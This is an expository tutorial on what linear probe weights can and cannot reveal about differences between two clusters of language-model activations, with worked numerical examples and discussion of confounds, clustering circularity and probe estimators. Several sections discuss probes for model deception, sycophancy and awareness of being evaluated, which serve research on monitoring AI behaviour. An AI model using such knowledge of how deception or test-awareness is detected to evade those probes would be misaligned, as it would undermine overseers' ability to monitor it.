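# Using linear probe weights to explain what separates two clusters of model activations

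## What a linear probe can say about two clusters of activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without changing the network. If the probe can separate two groups of activations, such as those a language model computes on honest text and those it computes on deceptive text, then the groups differ in some way. People usually also want to know what the difference is, and the probe's weights seem the obvious place to look because they determine how the probe sorts the activations. Whether the weights can explain the difference depends on a few definitions and on an assumption about how networks store concepts.

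### Activations, clusters and scores

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation* and written h. Most work on probes takes h from the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models respond to conflicts between values, h has 8,192 entries and comes from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take an activation for every token at a middle layer. Their simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. That work informed the probes Google has deployed in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

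A *cluster* is one of the two groups of activations being compared, A or B. A researcher may form the clusters from labels or find them with an algorithm.

The probe gives each activation a score:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The *weight vector* w has one entry for each entry of h, and the constant b sets where the dividing line falls. The probe assigns an activation to A if its score is positive and to B if it is negative. For example, suppose each cluster has four activations with two coordinates each, and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −3.5. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard fitting method, gives these weights for these eight points, up to scale. The activation h = (6, 3) scores 2×6 − 1×3 − 3.5 = 5.5, so the probe assigns it to A.

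| Cluster A | Score | Cluster B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 5.5 | (3, 2) | 0.5 |
| (4, 1) | 3.5 | (1, 0) | −1.5 |
| (4, 3) | 1.5 | (1, 2) | −3.5 |
| (2, 1) | −0.5 | (−1, 0) | −5.5 |

The probe makes two mistakes, one in each cluster. A common summary of its performance is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random member of A scores above a random member of B. The probe orders 15 of the 16 such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing b doesn't affect it.

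Four more quantities describe the same eight points.

The *mean difference* Δ is the average of A minus the average of B. Here that is (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

The *within-cluster covariance* Σ records how the coordinates vary together inside the clusters. We compute it by subtracting from each activation the mean of its own cluster, multiplying the deviations for each pair of coordinates, and averaging the products over all activations. In the example, the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Because the covariance is positive, an activation with a high first coordinate tends to have a high second one too, inside either cluster.

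*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is defined as cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The *activation pattern* a is w multiplied by the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both clusters combined. It gives the direction in which activations move as the probe's score changes. For the eight points, a = (6.75, 2.25), which lies exactly along Δ.

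The weight vector w is at a 45-degree angle to Δ, since the cosine between them is 5/(√5 × √10), or about 0.71. The two vectors also have opposite signs on the second coordinate, where A has the higher average but the probe's weight is negative. Scoring each activation by Δ·h instead of with the probe again gives an AUROC of 15/16. The two directions therefore separate these clusters equally well, but someone who inferred concepts from them would reach different conclusions about the second coordinate.

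### The assumption that concepts are directions

People try to interpret w or Δ because they believe that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the simplest version of this belief, in which each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If this is right, and the members of A contain one concept that the members of B lack, with everything else equal on average, then everything else cancels in the subtraction and Δ is that concept's vector. Explaining the difference between the clusters would then only require identifying which concept Δ represents.

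This belief is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025, and found that a large share assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes. They distinguish a strong version, which claims that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, which claims this only for some features. The strong version looks false. Among the counterexamples they collect, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to test because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to a specific model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

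The choice of feature can greatly affect a linear probe's accuracy. In a 2023 experiment described in the survey, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the stones of the player to move from the opponent's. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model stores the board in a non-linear form.

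Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear structure is necessary. Parts of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) read the residual stream through linear maps. If such a map recovers a feature, they argue, the relevant part of h must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. In the simplest case that subspace is a single direction d, and every activation expressing the feature splits as h = αd + η, where α varies with the context and η, which is orthogonal to d, holds everything else. The theorem's definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem does not establish that honesty, for example, is a feature of this kind.

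In one experiment, a small transformer trained on modular division had a non-linear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other training runs, the model learned an orderly circular arrangement of the numbers, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

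### Why a single coordinate usually means little

A probe's weight vector has one weight per coordinate, but in the residual stream, asking what the coordinates with the largest weights represent is rarely informative. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinate axes there, so a feature can lie in any direction. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also predicts that the coordinate axes have no special meaning, except for quirks that the training algorithm may introduce.

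Suppose we rotate the axes for the eight points so that every vector turns 45 degrees clockwise. The activation (6, 3) becomes (6.36, −2.12) and the weight vector (2, −1) becomes (0.71, −2.12). Their dot product is still 9, and the other points also keep their scores. The probe's direction relative to the points is the same, but the weight with the larger absolute value is now on the second coordinate instead of the first. The ranking of coordinates by weight therefore depends on the choice of axes.

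The coordinate axes do matter to the computation inside a transformer's MLP blocks, which apply a non-linear function to each number separately. Individual coordinates there, called neurons, often respond to something a person can recognise.

Recent measurements also weaken the claim that residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 language models and matched each of a set of targets to the single coordinate that correlated with it best. The targets included the units of other models, human brain responses and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They then rotated the axes at random and matched again. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation should not have lowered the correlations, but it did so slightly and consistently. Between models,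 the average correlation on held-out sentences fell from 0.27 to 0.25; for linguistic features, the drop ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. A rotation optimised to match the targets gave higher correlations than the original axes in all 12 models on every target, mostly by a wide margin. A residual-stream coordinate thus carries slightly more meaning than a random direction but much less than a well-chosen one, so a ranking of weights is a poor basis for naming concepts.

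### Three questions that people run together

Someone who presents probe weights as an explanation may be answering any of three questions. Can a probe tell the clusters apart? What differs between them? Does the model use that difference when it produces its output?

Probes were first used on neural networks to test whether classes could be told apart. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network. They trained these probes separately so that they could not influence the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at different locations. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio used probes to ask whether there is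 "any information about factor ____" in a given part of the model. Their evidence consists of error rates, and they did not interpret the probes' individual weights.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 training examples will fit those examples perfectly whether or not the clusters really differ, so only its score on held-out data counts. The choice of held-out data also matters. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) discusses a classifier that uses brain recordings to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. If it is tested on new recordings of the same two pictures, success is almost no evidence that the recordings distinguish cats from dogs in general, because any two different pictures produce different responses as early as the retina. The test has to use pictures of other cats and dogs.

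A linear probe that separates two clusters of activations doesn't show what differs between them. Cats and dogs, for example, differ in ear shape, eye shape and much else, and any of these differences could account for the result. To find out which ones do, people look at the probe's weights. Brain imaging researchers have been interpreting classifier weights for longer. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) set off a lasting dispute in that field over whether a large weight marks a measurement that differs between conditions or one that merely helps the classifier cancel noise.

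Lee and colleagues treat the model's use of information as a separate claim that a probe cannot support by itself, since information can be present in an activation without affecting the output. Testing that claim requires changing the activation and observing the result.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses probes to look for signs of deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The study took 306 true facts, cut each one off before its end, and presented it twice as the opening of an assistant's reply. In one version the instructions described the assistant as honest, and in the other as deceptive. The probes used only the activations on the unfinished fact, whose wording is the same in both versions. On held-out facts, three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000, so the two clusters were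 easy to tell apart.

The probes that separated the first two clusters perfectly may have detected something closer to the word *deceptive* in the instructions than to deception in general or an intention to deceive. A perfect AUROC is consistent with either explanation. On a different collection, in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie and the honest and deceptive answers differ in their text, the best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.706, so much of what separated the first two clusters did not carry over. When Bajwa and Poesio added the probe directions to the activations, the direction that detected a behaviour best was not usually the one that changed the model's judgements most.

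### One probe, or two sets of weights

Researchers compare weights in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse because both describe "the difference between A and B".

The simpler comparison uses one probe with labels A and B. Its weight vector w separates the two clusters, and the goal is to explain the gap between them. The deception probes above and the eight-point example are both of this type.

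The alternative is to fit a separate probe for the same property in each group and compare the two weight vectors. This tests whether the property lies along the same direction in both groups. Neither probe is trained to tell the groups apart. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares truthfulness probes from different domains and calls their weight vectors w_A and w_B, where A and B are the domains the probes were fitted on. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fits one direction per language in a study of human affect and takes the cosine between the directions.

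The results of the two comparisons can be unrelated. English and French sentences may form clusters so far apart that a single probe separates them without error, while true and false statements differ along the same direction in each language. Conversely, two groups of activations may have the same mean, so Δ is zero, but still need quite different probe weights to predict the same property.

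## Defining the two clusters

A probe's weights describe a boundary between two particular groups of activations, so what they can explain depends on how the researcher formed the groups. A researcher can label inputs and group their activations by label, write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, or use a clustering algorithm to divide the activations.

### Labels on inputs

When the clusters come from labels, w and Δ can reflect any difference between the two collections of texts, whether or not the label refers to it. A property that differs along with the concept of interest is a *confound*. Common confounds are length, topic, format and the position of the token whose activation is used.

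*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. The researchers projected last-token activations onto a direction and compared 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, with 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. But the two sets of prompts also differ in source, topic and format, and a direction that tracked any of these could have scored as well. Heidari and colleagues cite a control with a random direction as evidence that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but this control doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a random direction would also do worse than one that tracked format.

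If deceptive texts are longer on average than honest ones, Δ can include that difference in length. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 2 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, and the second is the text's length in words divided by 10. Two deceptive texts of 30 and 50 words and two honest texts of 10 and 30 words give Δ = (2, 2), so length contributes as much to Δ as deception does. If the honest texts also have 30 and 50 words, Δ is (2, 0).

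Message length can also affect Δ through averaging. Chat models wrap every message in template tokens that mark who is speaking. In one pair of messages that Bajwa and Poesio used to train a probe for high-stakes situations, the high-stakes message has 24 content tokens and the low-stakes one has 19, and each has 31 template tokens. Template tokens would therefore make up 56% of an average over all tokens for the high-stakes message and 62% for the low-stakes one, and Δ would include that difference. Bajwa and Poesio left out the template tokens for a different reason, which was that they made up 53% of the tokens in that training set and diluted the signal.

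*Matching* means choosing the texts so that the two collections agree on a property such as length. It removes only differences that someone thought to match. Training a classifier on surface features alone can measure how much of the separation between the collections those features still explain.

### Contrasting pairs

A researcher who writes the texts can match them much more closely by making two versions of each. Suppose the two versions in pair i share a part sᵢ, which holds the topic, the style and everything else they have in common, and that the contrast adds the same vector c to one of them. Then

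h⁺ᵢ = sᵢ + c + noise,  h⁻ᵢ = sᵢ + noise

and subtracting within the pair leaves c plus noise. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise.

The average of the within-pair differences is exactly Δ, so subtracting within pairs adds nothing. Pairing helps because every sᵢ appears once in each cluster. If a probe is fitted on the individual activations without subtracting, the sᵢ still vary within each cluster, and this variation can influence w.

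Subtraction cancels only what the two members of a pair share. In one of the deception pairs from Bajwa and Poesio, both versions have 56 tokens, so even the seven tokens they probed are at the same positions. Their high-stakes pairs match much more loosely. In the pair above, one message asks for help designing a park and the other concerns a dam that may fail. The two messages differ in wording, length and topic, and subtraction removes none of these differences. Averaging over pairs removes them only if they vary unsystematically from pair to pair.

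Pairing cannot remove a difference that always changes with the contrast, such as the word *deceptive* in the instructions. The 16 pairs behind the evaluation-awareness direction have a similar problem. In the example that Heidari and colleagues give, one prompt begins "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". These openings differ both in whether a test is going on and in whether the other party is a person or a machine. Adding pairs with human evaluators and AI users would separate these two differences, but adding more pairs with the same two descriptions would not.

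Adding cases that break the link partly solves the problem. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. If the comparison cluster held only disagreements, a probe could succeed by detecting agreement, so they included replies that agree with a user who is right. These make up 29% of that cluster. Agreement still predicts the label well. A probe that detected only agreement would order 71% of the cross-cluster pairs correctly and tie on the other 29%, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A sycophancy probe has to beat that figure before we can learn much about sycophancy from its weights.

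### Clusters found by an algorithm

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what the groups are. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for them in ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, by estimating how densely the activations fill the space around each image. Each density peak too high to be a chance fluctuation defines a group. Layer 34 has a single peak. By layer 97 there are two, one for animals and one for objects, and peaks for individual classes appear around layer 140.

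Unlike the more common *k-means* algorithm, which requires the user to set the number of clusters beforehand, this method can detect that there is only one group. Chen and Witten describe the usual k-means procedure in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022). It starts with randomly chosen observations as centres, assigns every observation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its observations, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

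With two clusters, an activation goes to A if it is closer to the centre m_A than to m_B. Writing out |h − m_A|² < |h − m_B|² and cancelling |h|² gives

(m_A − m_B)·h − (|m_A|² − |m_B|²)/2 > 0

K-means with two clusters assigns each activation to the nearer centre, and this rule is a linear probe. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the line between the centres. Since the centres are the cluster means, its weight vector is Δ, the difference between those means. A linear probe can therefore always separate two k-means clusters perfectly, so an AUROC of 1 is not evidence that the activations fall into distinct groups.

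The eight points from the previous section show this. With the original labels, the probe put (3, 2) and (2, 1) on the wrong sides and had an AUROC of 0.94. If we discard the labels and run k-means from the two old cluster means, the algorithm switches the cluster assignments of only these two points and then stops. The new Δ is (3.5, 1.5), and scoring the points by it gives an AUROC of 1. The AUROC rose because k-means changed the groups to ones that a flat boundary can separate.

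When k-means splits a single elongated cloud of activations, it tends to cut across the longest axis, so the probe's weight vector w will point roughly along the direction in which the activations vary most. The weights still describe this division correctly, and the direction may be worth knowing, but the activations vary continuously along it, so it doesn't explain why there would be two kinds of activation.

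### Why the usual tests fail

A significance test doesn't help if it uses the same data as the clustering. Suppose we draw 100 values from one bell curve with standard deviation 1 and split them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the means differ by 1.6 standard deviations. Within each half the standard deviation is only about 0.6, which makes the t statistic

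t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

A t-statistic above 2 usually counts as significant. Here it is 13, even though the data contain no groups, because the halves were chosen using the values themselves. The usual threshold assumes they were chosen without looking at the values.

The error is just as severe in more realistic settings. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) simulated data with no groups, divided them into three clusters, and applied a standard test to two of the clusters. The test should have given a false alarm in 5% of the runs, but it gave one in 85 to 100% of them.

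Testing on held-out data doesn't solve this problem. If we draw another 100 values from the same bell curve and label them with the old cut near zero, the means again differ by about 1.6 and t is again about 13, because each value still determines its own label. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated data sets that had no groups. They clustered one part of each data set, gave every remaining point the majority label of its three nearest neighbours in the first part, and tested only the remaining points. The test still rejected the null hypothesis far too often. A probe on k-means clusters has the same weakness, since its AUROC on new activations labelled by the same boundary is also 1.

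### Remedies and what they assume

*Selective inference* corrects the test by accounting for the clustering. Gao and colleagues compare the observed difference only with differences that could arise in data sets where the algorithm returns the same clusters. To find these, they keep each cluster's shape fixed, move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres, and record the distances at which the algorithm still returns them. The p-value is the probability, if the true means are equal, of a distance at least as large as the observed one, given that it is among the recorded distances.

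For the median split, we can do this calculation by hand. Moving the halves apart never changes the split, but moving them together changes it once they overlap. With 100 draws, the gap between the two middle values is typically about 0.025, so the split stays the same only if the difference in means is above 1.575. For two halves of 50 chosen in advance, that difference would have a standard deviation of 0.2. Given that it exceeds 1.575, the chance that it reaches 1.6 is about 0.37, which is no evidence of groups. If the gap were 0.1, this p-value would fall to about 0.02. The evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the gap and very little on the size of the difference in means.

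The calculation assumes that the observations are independent and normally distributed, with the same known variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Chen and Witten make the same assumptions in their version for k-means, and *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (Yun and Barber, 2023) drops only the requirement that the variance is known. Activations have correlated coordinates, and in simulations by Chen and Gao, tests that ignored such correlations gave too many false positives. Using the covariance of the whole sample avoids these false positives but makes real groups hard to detect, because that covariance includes the distance between the groups.

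Chen and Gao's own test doesn't require a known covariance, but the two clusters together must contain at least two more observations than there are coordinates. Activations with 8,192 entries therefore need at least 8,194 independent observations, or must first be reduced to fewer coordinates. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the approach to individual coordinates. Even a valid rejection doesn't necessarily mean there are two separate groups, because these tests allow every observation its own true mean, and a smooth continuum of means can also lead to a rejection.

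*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to test whether clusters found in a neural network's internal representation differ in features of the input. The network must be piecewise linear and trained on other data, and the inputs must follow a normal distribution with known covariance. Language models don't meet these conditions, because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear and text isn't normally distributed.

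*Data thinning* splits every observation in two instead of splitting the set of observations. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give the recipe. For a bell curve with variance σ² and an even split, we draw random noise e with variance σ²/4 and form

x₁ = x/2 + e,  x₂ = x/2 − e

The x terms contribute σ²/4 to the covariance between x₁ and x₂, and the e terms contribute −σ²/4, so x₁ and x₂ are independent. We can cluster the x₁ values and test whether the x₂ values differ between clusters. Each x₂ takes the cluster label of its matching x₁, which isn't possible with an ordinary held-out set. In the median-split example, the x₂ values of the two groups would differ in mean only by chance.

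The halves are independent only if we know σ². If we use a wrong value v, they have covariance (σ² − v)/4 and the circularity partly returns. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* that when there are real clusters, the noise has to match the variance inside each of them. Estimating that variance requires knowing the clusters, which the analysis was supposed to find. The variance of the whole sample is too large, and using it in their simulations led to false positives when the algorithm had split one real cluster in two.

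Another possibility is to cluster on one set of features and explain the clusters with another. Doimo grouped images by their activations alone and then looked up which categories they belonged to. The two sets must not share noise. Two halves of the coordinates of h fail this condition because the coordinates are correlated, and neighbouring layers of a language model fail it because they share most of the residual stream. Human annotations of the texts are a better choice. They can show that texts on one side of the cut are longer or angrier, but not that there are two groups, since a cut through a continuum of text lengths would give the same result.

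Answering that question requires a comparison with data that have no groups. *ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes such a comparison for gene activity in cells, where researchers routinely cluster the cells and then list the genes that differ between clusters. It simulates cells of a single type, with the same gene averages, variances and correlations as the real data. It then runs the same clustering and the same test on both data sets and subtracts each gene's simulated score from its real one. In simulations with only one cell type, every gene the ordinary procedure reported was a false discovery. ClusterDE kept the false discovery rate below its 5% target with three of five tests, but the rates with the other two were 16% and 28%.

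The simulated data must preserve the correlations. Song and colleagues got worse results when they shuffled each gene's values separately across the cells, which destroys the correlations. For activations, the simplest reference is a single multivariate bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the two clusters combined. AUROC is useless for comparing the real and simulated data because k-means makes it 1 in both. The difference in means is not much better. In standard deviations of the pooled values, it is 1.6 for a bell curve split in half and can't exceed 2 for two clusters of equal size, however tight and far apart they are. The depth of the dip in density between the clusters is more informative. However, real activations that form one lopsided cloud will also differ from a bell curve, even though they contain no groups.

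### Texts as the unit, and unequal clusters

All these methods assume independent observations, but tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and a context, and later activations depend on earlier ones. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) warns that tests that ignore such dependence fail to control false positives. Suppose we take 200 tokens from each of ten texts, and any two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.2 in some coordinate. The average of the 2,000 values is then only as precise as an average of about 49 independent values, since 2,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.2) ≈ 49.

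All tokens from the same text should therefore go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe can score well by recognising the text. Both members of a contrasting pair should also stay in the same set, so Bajwa and Poesio held out whole facts. If a pair were split, a probe that had memorised a fact in training would be tested on it with the opposite label, which would lower its score. Bajwa and Poesio's role-playing collection has 742 examples from 371 scenarios, so an error estimate should treat each scenario as one unit.

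Unequal cluster sizes also cause problems. If 90% of the activations belong to A, a probe that always predicts A is 90% accurate, though its AUROC is 0.5. The precision of Δ depends mostly on the smaller cluster. In a coordinate with standard deviation 1, the standard error of Δ is 0.063 for two clusters of 500 and 0.105 for clusters of 900 and 100. Adding another 9,000 activations to the larger cluster only lowers it to 0.10. The activation pattern a also changes, because the combined covariance is Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where p is the share of activations in A. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for equal clusters to 0.09 for a 9-to-1 ratio.

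Imbalance can also stop k-means from finding a small group that exists. The algorithm searches for the division that minimises the total squared distance from the activations to their cluster centres. Suppose two real groups of 900 and 100 activations lie 2 standard deviations apart. Dividing them correctly lowers the total by 1,000 × 0.09 × 2² = 360. Splitting all 1,000 activations in half along an unrelated direction lowers it by about 637, so the correct division does not minimise the total. With 500 activations in each group, the correct division lowers the total by 1,000, which is more than the unrelated split does.

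## Fitting the probe and putting its weights in comparable units

The weights depend on how the researcher fits the probe, even for the same two clusters. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted three kinds of linear probe to activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The system prompt and user message made incompatible demands, for instance with one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. Cluster A held activations from cases where the model went on to obey the system prompt, and cluster B held those from cases where it obeyed the user.

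At their best layers, the mean difference, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on A and on B) of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 0.80, so the mean difference did almost no better. The three directions were only weakly aligned. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.01.

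### Five estimators

The *mean difference* needs no optimisation, since w is just the gap between the cluster averages m_A and m_B:

w = Δ = m_A − m_B

It is the best linear score if both clusters are Gaussian and spread equally in every direction, so that Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix I. People use it mostly for steering or when they have few examples.

The *Fisher discriminant*, which linear discriminant analysis computes, also takes the within-cluster covariance into account:

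w = Σ⁻¹Δ

This direction maximises (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw), the squared gap between the clusters' average scores divided by the variance of the scores inside the clusters. For the eight points from the first section, Σ⁻¹Δ is (2, −1) and gives a ratio of 5, while Δ = (3, 1) gives a ratio of 4. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC if both clusters are bell-shaped and share the covariance Σ. The drawback is having to estimate Σ, which has more than 8 million distinct entries when h has 4,096.

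*Logistic regression* converts the score into a probability that the activation belongs to A, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). With y = 1 for members of A and y = −1 for members of B, it minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + (λ/2)|w|²

The second term is an L2 (*ridge*) penalty, and λ sets its strength. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of belonging to A are a linear function of h, but makes no other assumption about the shape of the clusters. It is a common choice for detection probes.

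A *support vector machine* (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. When a flat boundary can separate the clusters, the SVM minimises |w|² subject to

y(w·h + b) ≥ 1 for every training activation

The nearest activations then lie at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. When no boundary separates the clusters, the usual version allows some activations to violate the margin but penalizes each violation. Fitting an SVM requires no assumption about the distribution of the activations, but the resulting direction depends only on those at the edge of the gap, the *support vectors*. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes SVMs and logistic regression as the usual ways to find concept directions in image-recognition networks.

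An *L1-penalised probe* replaces |w|² in the penalty with |w₁| + |w₂| + …, which drives many weights to exactly zero. This probe suits clusters that differ in a few meaningful coordinates, such as individual neurons or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents activations as combinations of learned directions). In the residual stream, a short list of coordinates with nonzero weights means little because the coordinate axes are largely arbitrary.

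### Regularisation changes the direction

The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant are the two ends of one family:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions in which the activations vary independently within the clusters. Along each one, the formula divides the component of Δ by e + λ, where e is the variance in that direction. This divisor is close to e when e is much larger than λ, as in the Fisher discriminant, and close to λ when e is much smaller. When λ is much larger than every variance, the formula divides all components almost equally, so w_λ points almost exactly along Δ.

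For the eight points, w_λ is proportional to (2 + 3λ, λ − 1).

| λ | w_λ at unit length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.94 |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | (1.00, 0.08) | 0.94 |
| 10 | (0.96, 0.27) | 0.94 |
| very large (mean difference) | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.94 |

The weight on the second coordinate goes from negative through zero to positive, while the AUROC stays the same. A researcher who picks λ by its AUROC could therefore choose any λ in this table. The next section covers which end of the table better describes how the clusters differ.

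The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-cluster variance per coordinate. For the eight points, τ is 1.5. At the layers they studied, τ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so λ = 1 would give almost the mean difference in Llama but only a very weak adjustment in Gemma. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to Σ and to a round covariance with the same total variance.

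They tested how well 13 values of λ and the mean difference separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews in three models. Held-out AUROC was highest near λ = τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. So on real activations, the choice of λ can greatly affect separation as well as the weights.

### When logistic regression agrees with Fisher

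Suppose both clusters are bell-shaped with the same covariance Σ. Apart from a constant, the log-odds that an activation h belongs to A are

−½(h − m_A)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m_A) + ½(h − m_B)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m_B)

The two terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancel, so the log-odds are (Σ⁻¹Δ)·h plus a constant. This is the linear form that logistic regression assumes, with weights Σ⁻¹Δ. With enough examples and no penalty, logistic regression finds these weights, including their length. If the clusters have different covariances, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and the two methods generally give different directions.

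A strong L2 penalty pulls logistic regression towards the mean difference instead. When w is close to zero, the probe assigns nearly the same probability to every example, and the minimum lies near

w = p(1 − p)Δ/λ

where p is the share of examples in A. So "a logistic regression probe" can mean anything from a covariance-adjusted direction to something close to Δ.

Conventions for λ also differ in whether the loss is summed or averaged over examples. With 500 examples, a penalty of λ = 10, the value Bajwa and Poesio use for their logistic probes, is 500 times weaker if the loss is summed than if it is averaged. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) average the loss and choose λ by accuracy on validation data. They then refit on the training and validation data together, reducing λ in proportion to the larger sample to keep the penalty the same relative to the summed loss.

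Across six language models and six datasets, tuning λ this way raised test accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.5 percentage points compared with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and by 7.2 points compared with the mean difference. In a simplified mathematical model of the problem, the fitted vector has a component of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular component of length σ. Its cosine with the true direction is therefore α/√(α² + σ²). Since λ affects both lengths, there is a reason to tune it even if only the direction matters, though real activations have no known "true direction" to check the result against.

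### More coordinates than examples

Probe datasets often have fewer examples than h has coordinates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* warned that such a probe fits its training examples whether or not the clusters really differ. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) includes a short argument for why. Write the n training activations as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as a vector y. When the coordinates far outnumber the examples, XXᵀ almost certainly has an inverse, and the weights

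w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

score every member of A exactly 1 and every member of B exactly −1. Adding any vector at right angles to all the training activations leaves these scores unchanged. With 100 examples and 8,192 coordinates, such vectors fill 8,092 dimensions. Some of the directions that fit the training data generalise well and others don't, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, and the training scores are no help in telling them apart.

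The smallest example has one activation in each cluster, (2, 1) in A and (−2, −1) in B. The weights (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) all score A's activation 1 and B's −1. Depending on which of these the probe has, its second weight could suggest that the second coordinate counts for A, doesn't count, or counts against A.

Unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution here. If w scores both activations correctly, doubling w always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a correct score of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero. The weights grow for as long as the optimiser runs, so their length depends on when it stopped.

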